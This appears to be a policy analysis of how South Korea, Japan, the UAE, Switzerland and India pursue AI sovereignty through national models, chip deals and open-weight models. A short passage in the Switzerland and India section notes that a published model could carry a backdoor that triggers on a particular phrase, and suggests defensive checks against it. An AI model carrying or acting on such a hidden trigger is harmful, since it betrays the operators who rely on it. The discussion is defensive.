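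Whether this kind of borrowing matters depends on what a country is worried about. Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded, so Naver's model would have kept working if Alibaba had cut off access. Naver would have a problem later if Alibaba stopped publishing better components and Naver couldn't make its own. Borrowed weights might also contain a hidden flaw or loyalty. But training material written by a foreign model can pass on some of that model's biases too, even to a model trained from scratch.

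The ministry therefore tested one kind of mastery, the ability to build a model, which was reasonable for a project meant to create Korean developers. The government could have kept Naver's model if it had only wanted one that nobody could switch off.

### A bigger bet on the frontier

By the summer of 2026, officials doubted that the contest could reach its original goal. Ryu Je-myung, a vice-minister, said the gap with the frontier had widened since Anthropic announced Mythos in April. He also said 1,000 chips per team were too few to catch up, as 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Companies and experts had told the ministry to concentrate its resources instead of dividing them among competitors.

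The ministry plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and companies would have to match that amount. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), 3.9 trillion won would go towards 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the other 800 billion towards training data.

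That is about $290,000 per chip, which looks very expensive. Tom's Hardware reports quotes of $5–7 million for a rack of 72 chips, or less than $100,000 each. Buildings, storage and several years of electricity may account for some of the difference.

Even with matching private money, the programme would have about $7 billion, a seventh of what OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 alone. Ryu accepts that competing with the richest American companies on equal terms is unrealistic. He hopes to get close to the best Chinese open models, and thinks that would be good enough to solve a great many problems.

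South Korea can already download such models for free, so the programme is mainly insurance against Chinese developers no longer publishing them, the kind of insurance Mistral's Arthur Mensch recommends. It would also give Korean officials a model whose training they can inspect. But $7 billion is a lot to pay for this, since South Korea could store copies of today's best open models for almost nothing. The extra money would protect it only against falling behind later.

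The original contest continues alongside the new programme. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are competing for two final places, which the ministry plans to award in February 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) quotes academics who fear that running two tracks will duplicate spending on datasets, and that users will abandon the contest's models if the frontier programme succeeds.

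In November, LG reported that K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of automating office tasks, up from 16.9 for the previous version eight weeks earlier. The new score was almost the same as that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, cautions that LG ran the tests itself and compared its model with one of DeepSeek's lighter ones. Such a large jump in one area could also mean that LG trained the model specifically for those tasks.

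On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for the science ministry's AI work, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry had asked for the same total in September, so the frontier programme probably got most or all of the funding requested for it.

The most immediate use of Korean models is a free public service called "AI for Everyone", which SK Telecom, Kakao and KT were due to launch on 15 December. According to Infobae's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026), the science minister said the service had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services. That claim is hard to reconcile with December's index, on which the main Korean models scored between 8 and 14. A service can be better than its model's score suggests, especially for everyday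 questions, but the claim is worth little until the government says which services it tested and how.

ITHome also reports that each provider of the service must use its own Korean model for at least half of all usage and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30 per cent. If Washington cut off every American model, at least four-fifths of the service should keep working. The rule also gives Korean developers millions of potential users who can show them where their models fail, but those users will get worse answers in the meantime if the foreign models are better.

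### Japan's Noetra

Noetra's main companies are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. According to the joint announcement published by Honda, *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, Noetra will develop a multimodal model for robots and other "physical AI" (AI that acts in the real world). Such a model can work with images and other signals as well as text.

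SoftBank and NEC will develop the AI, and Honda will be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The venture planned to hire about 100 AI engineers. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, argues that no company can assemble the necessary computing power, data and technology alone (reported in Verdict).

The money comes largely from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. IDC (2026), a research firm, says that the ministry's FRONTia Project commits one trillion yen (more than $6 billion), including 387.3 billion yen in the first year. TechSpot reports that Noetra and AIST, a national research institute, jointly won the public tender.

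Nvidia (2026) announced in July that Noetra plans a data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips and 140 megawatts of power. That is nearly three times as many chips as South Korea wants for its frontier programme, but only about a quarter as many as in Woodward and Rogoyski's frontier cluster. Tom's Hardware estimates that the racks would cost between $1.9 billion and $2.7 billion. The announcement included no timetable, and the data centre will probably open in stages.

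IDC calls the plan "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence" because one American company would supply its processors. Mistral and South Korea's frontier programme have the same weakness, although Korean memory chips and Japanese chipmaking materials give the two countries some leverage.

### Why factory data might help

Developers train chat models mostly on text and images from the internet, which companies in San Francisco can collect as easily as companies in Tokyo. Robots need information that is rarely online. For example, a video of a skilled worker fitting a rubber seal around a car door shows where the worker's hands go, but not how hard they press or how they respond when the seal starts to slip.

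A factory could record this with cameras and force sensors, along with whether each door later leaked. After thousands of doors, it would have examples that connect what the robot senses to what it should do and how well that worked, and a general model could learn from them. An American developer couldn't copy these examples from the web, so it would have to pay the manufacturer or build its own factory. IT-Online describes FRONTia as combining Japan's manufacturing expertise and real-world industrial data with technology from global companies.

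The argument depends on manufacturers sharing their data. A recording of how Honda fits door seals may reveal something useful to another carmaker, and Noetra's 44 investors have their own secrets to protect. The data may also be harder to combine than text, because the same force reading means something different on a robot with a longer arm. If each company keeps its best data to itself, Noetra could have a large computer but only ordinary examples to train on.

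China is the biggest problem for this strategy. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 44,500 in Japan. If each robot produced equally useful data, China would be adding sources of data more than six times as fast as Japan. China also makes many of its own robots and has AI developers close to the frontier, so Chinese companies can combine robots, data and AI models at home.

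Japan's best reply is that its data may be more valuable for particular jobs, such as high-precision manufacturing, where its companies have decades of experience. Many factory owners in Japan, Europe and the United States would also hesitate to let a Chinese company's robots record their production lines, which could leave Noetra with a good market even if Chinese robots were cheaper and somewhat better.

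Better simulation could weaken both countries' advantage. If robots can practise most tasks in a realistic virtual factory, developers will need fewer recordings from real factories. General models might also improve enough that a robot can learn a new task from a few examples. A manufacturer would then gain more from the best general model, wherever it came from, than from its own recordings.

### A general model or an industrial one

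The two strategies protect against different dangers. If American companies stopped serving South Korea, officials could use a Korean model to draft letters and summarise claims, though less well than before. Noetra's model might do some of this, but its developers are building it to control machines. It would be more useful against the economic risk that foreign companies automate manufacturing first and take the profits and tax revenue.

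South Korea faces the same danger. Its science ministry also funds AI for robots, but the ministry's September proposal set aside about 796 billion won for data centres, physical AI and chips combined, compared with 5.6 trillion for leading models and related technology, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Those priorities are questionable because South Korea's strengths are so similar to Japan's. A Korean general model has to compete with free Chinese ones, while Korean factories have data that Chinese developers can't download.

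Japan's approach therefore looks like the better use of a few billion dollars, if the manufacturers share enough data to make it work. It leaves Japanese offices and ministries dependent on foreign general models, but Japan can prepare for losing access to them much more cheaply by keeping copies of open-weight models and the servers to run them.

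## The United Arab Emirates and alignment with the United States

South Korea and Japan are paying their own companies to build AI. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has built models too, but it now relies mainly on a bargain with the United States. The UAE supplies money, land and electricity, and follows American rules on who may have the technology. In return, American companies sell it their best chips and run their models there.

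Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this strategy alignment. An aligned country commits to one superpower's technology in exchange for access, security and lower costs, instead of buying from rival suppliers or pooling resources with other middle powers. Chatham House treats the UAE as an example of a country aligning from a position of strength.

### The terms

The UAE first tried to work with both the United States and China. Joshi writes that this failed in 2023, when the Biden administration restricted exports to the UAE because of its close ties to Chinese technology companies. The UAE then moved towards American suppliers. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI programme, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News.

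During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In exchange, it would get Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology.

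The promise about China may be less absolute than it sounds, because Joshi says the UAE kept several key Chinese partnerships as it moved towards American suppliers. The UAE also had to align its national security standards with American ones.

The United States permitted chip sales to the UAE in stages. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. In July 2026 Washington went much further and let the UAE government and approved companies buy processors without a licence. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran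 Conflict* connects the change to the war that began in February, so the UAE's military support was probably one reason for it.

The UAE is itself contributing a great deal of money and electricity. Joshi cites a report that it has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, or more than $13,000 per resident, though some of this is investment that may earn a return. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The four reactors at Barakah, the country's nuclear power station, supply about that much today.

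### What exists so far

Much of this is still a plan. The first part of the campus is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and only the first fifth of the cluster was due to open in 2026.

| | Announced | Reported progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts on one site of 26 square kilometres | Officials are revising the plan and will probably spread later phases across the country |
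| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, at a cost of $30 billion | Under construction |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts in 2026 | Almost finished in the autumn |
| Chips | Up to 35,000 authorised in 2025, and purchases without a licence since July 2026 | Some chips are running OpenAI's models in the UAE, but the number delivered is unclear |
| OpenAI's models in government | A five-year agreement, signed in November | A pilot scheme for food imports |

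El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as almost finished and quotes an executive of a state AI company who says that work never stopped during the war.

The first phase's 200 megawatts would run about 63,000 GB300s at the ratio of chips to power that Mistral plans for its Paris site. The chips authorised in November 2025 would have used little more than half of that capacity, even if G42 had received all of them. If each GB300 does the work of three H100s, the first phase would add about 3 per cent to the computing power that five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, and the full five gigawatts would add more than three-quarters. The UAE's importance to the AI industry therefore depends heavily on whether the later phases go ahead.

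### From Falcon to OpenAI

The UAE was an early builder of open-weight models. The best-known series, Falcon, comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi, though Joshi credits it to G42. In September 2023 the institute published Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token. That is nearly twice as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1 more than two years later.

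The institute didn't keep up that pace. The Falcon models it released in 2024 and 2025 had 34 billion weights or fewer, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models can be very useful, but they are not an attempt to match frontier models. South Korea's science ministry said in August 2026 that no model from outside the United States and China, which would include every Emirati model, had outscored Motif's on the Artificial Analysis index.

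Other Emirati models have narrower aims. Jais specialises in Arabic. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released in September 2025, is a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Its developers fine-tuned it from a version of Alibaba's Qwen, four months after the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. They did not need a Chinese partner because Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights.

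The government's newest projects use OpenAI's models instead. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several agreements that OpenAI signed on 2 November. In a food-import pilot, officials have put a set of regulations into a form that AI can read and use to help check applications. Each assessment cites the rule it is based on, and an official makes the final decision. Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess their risks. ADNOC, the state oil company, plans to use them to manage production.

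The food pilot looks like a sensible way to depend on a foreign supplier. If OpenAI's model became unavailable, inspectors could go back to checking applications by hand, and the machine-readable rules might work with another model. Mubadala has a subtler problem, because a fund that relies on OpenAI's model has good reason to get a second opinion on the model's answers about OpenAI or its competitors. Investors can ask any model about these companies.

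Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports the same shift across the Gulf, where most new deals apply existing technology instead of trying to advance the frontier. This may well be the better use of the money, but it means that the UAE is near the frontier only because it has access to other people's models. It could lose that access much faster than it could lose the ability to train its own.

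### Who controls the campus

G42 leads the project and is building Stargate UAE. The partners announced the cluster in May 2025 and said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Emirati law governs the buildings and power lines, but American law binds the two operators, and American export rules still apply to the chips after they arrive.

The campus is also not mainly for Emirati use. Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. It isn't clear whether the final agreement kept that split. Under that split, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year, enough for one of Woodward and Rogoyski's standard frontier clusters, but American companies would control four times as many.

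*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that American partnerships in the Gulf vary considerably in how much operational control the United States has and how much sovereignty the host keeps. The word "campus" is therefore a poor guide to who could run what during a dispute.

OpenAI's models for the Abu Dhabi government run on chips in the UAE, which should make it easier to keep government data there. The US government could still cut off access to the models. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports. A similar letter to OpenAI could stop the company from serving Emirati officials, even from a data centre in the UAE.

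The UAE could also shut the site down by cutting the power or seizing the building. If it seized the building, it would have a lot of very good chips and could run open-weight models on them until the chips wore out. But it would probably never be allowed to buy more, and it couldn't make OpenAI send it new models, so the threat is believable only if relations have already collapsed.

### The UAE in June 2026

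tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reports that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with everyone else, while Claude Opus 4.8 and older models kept working. The June letter made no exception for any country, and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 later that month were American.

Alignment with the United States therefore got the UAE no better treatment than France received, though France had made no comparable bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude more generally that a producing state can withdraw access "without regard to alliances".

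This was only a partial test of the bargain, though. Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities, so it couldn't have restored Fable 5 to Emiratis alone even if Washington had wanted that. The UAE's main partner is OpenAI, whose existing models the letter did not cover. A month after the letter, Washington gave the UAE its special status on chips. The relationship seems to have helped the UAE a great deal in getting hardware, but not at all in getting access to Anthropic's models in June.

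### A costly partner to abandon

The best argument for the strategy is that American companies would lose a lot if Washington cut the UAE off. Nvidia would lose a major customer, and OpenAI would lose government contracts and the use of a new data centre. OpenAI may soon depend even more on Gulf money. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that the region's funds are discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion. The whole round would pay for roughly five to seven months of the computing OpenAI has committed to for 2026. These companies would have a reason to lobby against a cut-off, so Joshi describes the UAE's investments as a form of geopolitical insurance.

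The UAE's money gives it more leverage before it is spent than after. Once Abu Dhabi has paid for a data centre in Texas, it can't move the building, and an American president could freeze its share. Washington would not want to lose such investments, but it can also threaten them. American equipment in Abu Dhabi gives the Emirati government similar leverage over the United States, so the country probably gets more protection from each dollar an American company spends there than from each dollar the UAE itself invests in America.

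Investment also deters cut-offs aimed at a single country much better than it deters general ones. For example, an official who wanted to punish the UAE over oil policy would have to consider what OpenAI and Nvidia stood to lose there. In June, Lutnick was worried about a model rather than any particular customer, so the UAE's investment hardly mattered.

The other danger is a change of policy in Washington. The United States restricted the UAE in 2023 but waived its chip licences in 2026, and a future president could reverse this just as quickly. The agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools runs until late 2031, nearly three years after Trump's term ends. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It recommends that countries get the terms in writing, including when either side may suspend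 them, and keep enough technical staff to switch if the terms get worse.

### Iranian drones

Iranian attacks caused the longest interruption to AI infrastructure in the UAE so far. In March 2026 they damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. By comparison, the US government's June order lasted less than three weeks and left most models available.

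In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Iran might have attacked the UAE over that base even without the AI deal, but a prominent American-backed data centre gives it another target.

This is the main reason officials want to spread the later phases across the country. Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but each would need its own power connection, cooling and protection, so the UAE would probably get less computing power for its money. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the military's most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

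### HUMAIN and countries with less money

Saudi Arabia is the obvious candidate to copy the UAE, since its economy is about twice as large. In May 2025 its sovereign wealth fund created HUMAIN, which plans to build its own data centres and AI models. The company agreed with Nvidia to build up to 500 megawatts of data centre capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

HUMAIN's plans have since grown faster than its funding. Al Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the company was planning more than six gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would build about 66 megawatts, or 1 per cent of the plan. The company says it is on schedule despite the war. But Just Security writes that its executives offered few specifics on a well-known Saudi podcast in May, and that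 some listeners mocked them online.

Saudi Arabia also remains outside the exemption that the UAE won in July. Wealth was evidently not enough, which fits the explanation that Washington was rewarding the UAE for its help against Iran. Other countries can't easily provide similar help, and many wouldn't want to.

A country with little money but plenty of land and cheap electricity could still offer a site to an American company and ask for a share of the computing power. It would have one advantage over the UAE, because the company would have paid for a building that it couldn't take home. But the company could remove the chips, or not replace them after a few years. The country would also have no investment fund to help it win support in Washington, so it would have to get its guarantees before construction began, while the company still needed its permission.

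A poorer country could also buy from the UAE. Joshi reports that G42 is setting up a network of AI facilities that it will build, own and operate for national governments. The country could get a supercomputer this way without paying for it up front, but the chips would still be American, so it would depend on Abu Dhabi as well as Washington.

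## Open-weight models as insurance in Switzerland and India

Even a country with nothing to offer Washington can download an open-weight model. Many good ones are free, and Switzerland and India have also funded some of their own. A government can keep using any of these models after a foreign company or its host state cuts off access to closed ones, so they serve as a kind of insurance. Their value as insurance depends on how good they are and whether anyone keeps publishing better ones.

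### What a country needs besides the weights

A model's weights are a file. When the labour ministry runs a downloaded copy on its own chips, it sends nothing to the developer, so the developer cannot cut off its access by closing an account. If the developer deleted the file from its website, copies already downloaded would still work.

The ministry loses this protection if it runs the model on somebody else's computers. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss a July 2026 letter in which the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, observes that customers will usually reach the largest models through a cloud provider even when the weights are public. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and to own enough chips to run them.

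Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. But running the model takes several million dollars' worth of chips, a steady supply of electricity, and engineers who can get the chips to work together. The ministry needs all of this in place before a cut-off, because afterwards everyone else will be trying to buy it too.

The ministry also has to decide whether to trust the file. Nobody can read trillions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, and a developer could have trained the model to behave well until its input contains a particular phrase, which testers may never try. But engineers can take some simple precautions. They can check that their copy matches the one the developer published, in case somebody has tampered with it, and run it on a network with no outside connection so that it can't send case files anywhere.

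A downloaded model doesn't get worse or better by itself. The ministry can give it the text of a new benefits law along with each claim, or fine-tune it on recent cases. But the ministry has to wait for somebody to publish a much better model.

### Apertus and the translators of Ticino

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the open-weight model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, acknowledges a grant from the supercomputing centre for work on Alps, its public supercomputer.

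By the rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, the training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

about three times as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1. If the Swiss chips worked as fast as SK Telecom's eventually did, the run needed about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost some $14 million at $2.50 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that. A rich country can easily afford this, particularly if it already owns the supercomputer.

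The developers call Apertus "fully open", which is a stronger claim than "open-weight". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese companies that publish their weights still keep their training data and code private. The Swiss team published its code, its instructions for assembling the data, and versions of the model saved during training. It used only openly available data and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to crawl them.

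This makes Apertus better insurance because outsiders can search the training data for planted material instead of guessing from the model's answers. Another institute could also continue the work if the Swiss team stopped, though it would need its own supercomputer.

However, Apertus is much weaker than the best models. CNAS says it performs below the frontier, and Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as Apertus. The Swiss also chose not to train on data that less scrupulous developers use. A Swiss ministry that wanted the most capable fallback would therefore download a foreign model.

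The best evidence that Apertus is useful comes from Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. The canton fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model did this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. CNAS doesn't say how many documents the canton used, who judged the translations, how big the difference was, or whether anyone had fine-tuned Llama Scout for the same job.

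A model fine-tuned on a canton's own documents should beat one that wasn't, even if it started out somewhat worse. Confidentiality doesn't favour Apertus either, because the canton could also have run Llama Scout on its own machines. The test suggests that a modest model can do a narrow job well after some extra training, but it is weak evidence that Switzerland had to train that model itself.

### Sarvam and subsidised computing in India

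India's government funds several models rather than relying on a single public one. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme with three main parts. The AIKosha platform offers curated datasets, a second scheme gives developers subsidised time on chips owned by several providers, and a third funds models for Indian languages, including those of BharatGen and the start-up Sarvam AI.

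The subsidy lowers the price of each chip-hour. Suppose a start-up needs 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, it would pay $5.4 million. If the government covered 40%, the start-up would pay about $3.2 million, and the government would not have to build a data centre. The government also chooses who receives scarce chips and for what purpose, which Chavez considers an important part of the programme.

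Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen's Param2 appeared at the same event. By mid-2026, CNAS had counted 11 government-backed AI projects in India, more than in any other country.

Indian languages give India a good reason to build its own models, because foreign models can handle them poorly and at a higher price. If a model splits text into tokens in a way designed mainly for English, an English word may be one token while a Tamil word becomes several. A document that takes three times as many tokens in Tamil as in English costs three times as much to process and uses up three times as much of the text the model can handle at once. An Indian developer can design the tokens for Indian scripts and collect speech and documents that are rare on the internet.

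The Indian model won't necessarily give better answers. Korean developers made a similar argument, but foreign models beat the Korean ones that Seoul National University tested in Korean. India's case is probably stronger for its smaller languages, which have much less text online than Korean, and weaker for Hindi.

There is more evidence that these models have been built than that people use them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that hospitals and schools, or at least health and education projects, have deployed Sarvam's models, but they give no numbers. "Deployed" could mean a pilot in three clinics or a service that millions of people rely on. Useful figures would include how many people return each week, and how many of them could have used ChatGPT but preferred Sarvam.

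Indian businesses also build on Chinese open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). CSET notes that much of Indian AI runs on Nvidia and AMD chips and in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the American government ordered those cloud companies to cut off India, Sarvam's weights would remain available, but a clinic that used Sarvam through one of them would lose its service until somebody moved the model to an Indian data centre.

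### How far behind the fallback would be

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This lag hardly matters for a hospital or a benefits office, since few public bodies adopt a new model within four months of its release.

The gap looked even smaller after Kimi K3 came out in July. An Atlantic Council report, cited in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, ranked the model fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards under its own licence, so a country could download the model.

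Kimi K3 lags further behind American models in cybersecurity than its average score on general tests suggests. The British and American testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at such tasks, completed 11.

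The testers call these results preliminary. They used only a few benchmarks, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on just one, so it has a wide margin of error. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the model.

The closed models were tested without their safeguards, so a security agency with an ordinary account, where those safeguards apply, would lose less by switching to Kimi K3 than the scores suggest. An agency with special access to a model like Mythos 5 would lose much more.

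The four-month figure also depends on a steady supply of new open-weight models. Suppose a country relies on one developer, which releases a model every six months that is four months behind the frontier on release day. The country's model is then ten months behind just before the next release, and seven months behind on average. If the developer releases only once a year, the lag reaches 16 months and averages ten. If it stops releasing models, the lag grows by a month every month. Several competing developers would fill some of the gaps between one another's releases, so a country does better if its supply doesn't depend on one company or one government.

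### Why the supply could dry up

The supply of open-weight models currently depends heavily on China. CSET reports that nine of the top ten open models by quality are Chinese. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter attracts users who compare prices, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably exaggerate the overall popularity of Chinese models.

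On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding advanced AI models to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure.

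No published Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition at the time, but Kimi K3 meets the second, and the next big models from DeepSeek and Z.ai probably would too. The third is so broad that it could catch a small model that leads in one speciality. The draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Beijing might also approve most licence applications to keep Chinese models popular abroad.

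Even so, the draft is badly suited to countries looking for insurance. Shivam notes that it would leave access through websites and APIs unrestricted. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models this way, but China can cut off that access at any time. The model files, which China can't take back, would need its permission.

The United States could also reduce the supply of open-weight models through rules that don't mention them. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and Moonshot trains its models largely on rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4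 might not appear until mid-2027.

The same report says Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. That suggests some Chinese progress came from copying American models, although Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains did. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

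American companies could release open models to replace some of the Chinese ones, but they have their own reasons not to. Many national models start from Meta's Llama, but Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Meta kept a newer model, Muse Spark, closed after the version without safeguards crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. As models get more capable, responsible developers may find more of them too dangerous to publish, and the first ones withheld could be those a country most wants as insurance.

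If American and Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, Mistral and the Swiss and Indian developers would still publish theirs, which is the best argument for funding them. Their models would set a minimum level of openly available capability that no decision in Washington or Beijing could lower, though a falling supply of foreign chips could stop these developers from raising it.

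### The fight over Chinese models in Washington

In July the Trump administration considered acting directly against the Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that it might ban the most advanced ones, and that some officials had tried to restrict foreign open models before. Another option was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American business with listed companies. By mid-October the government had done neither. It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

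An American ban wouldn't stop Ticino from running a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines, but it could remove the model from American clouds and download sites. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that Washington might also regulate which open models its allies may use. Washington could then cut a country off from both the closed models it uses and the open models that would replace them.

In its letter of 22 July, the Little Tech Association tried to prevent this by distinguishing between a model that a Chinese company operates remotely and a copy that an American company runs itself. It accepted stricter rules for remotely operated models in sensitive government systems, but saw no need for them when an American company runs the copy, unless somebody in China still had control or could see the data.

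*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and many others published two days later, argued more broadly that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. It also said that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

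Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two closed-model developers were warning Washington about those dangers in powerful open-weight models. Trump adviser David Sacks was among the critics who said the warnings could lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Google later added their names to the letter, but Anthropic didn't.

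Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his objections in a company post. He opposes a ban because criminals and foreign armies wouldn't obey one. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years.

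Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic loses sales when customers switch to free ones. The letter is more convincing about software, where one company's fix can protect everyone within days, and Amodei is more convincing about biology. Safeguards do little to resolve the disagreement, because users can train them out of an open-weight model, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in the British and American tests.

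Amodei opposes a ban, but his position could still harm Switzerland or India. If controls on chips and distillation work as he hopes, Chinese developers will publish weaker models, or publish them later. He would consider that loss acceptable for keeping a dangerous capability away from an authoritarian state. But countries that use those models as insurance would bear part of the loss, and nobody has offered them a replacement.

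### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so that foreign adversaries couldn't keep their messages secret. Companies sold weakened versions of their programs abroad. But the mathematics was public, and anyone could copy a program over the internet. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000, after pressure from industry.

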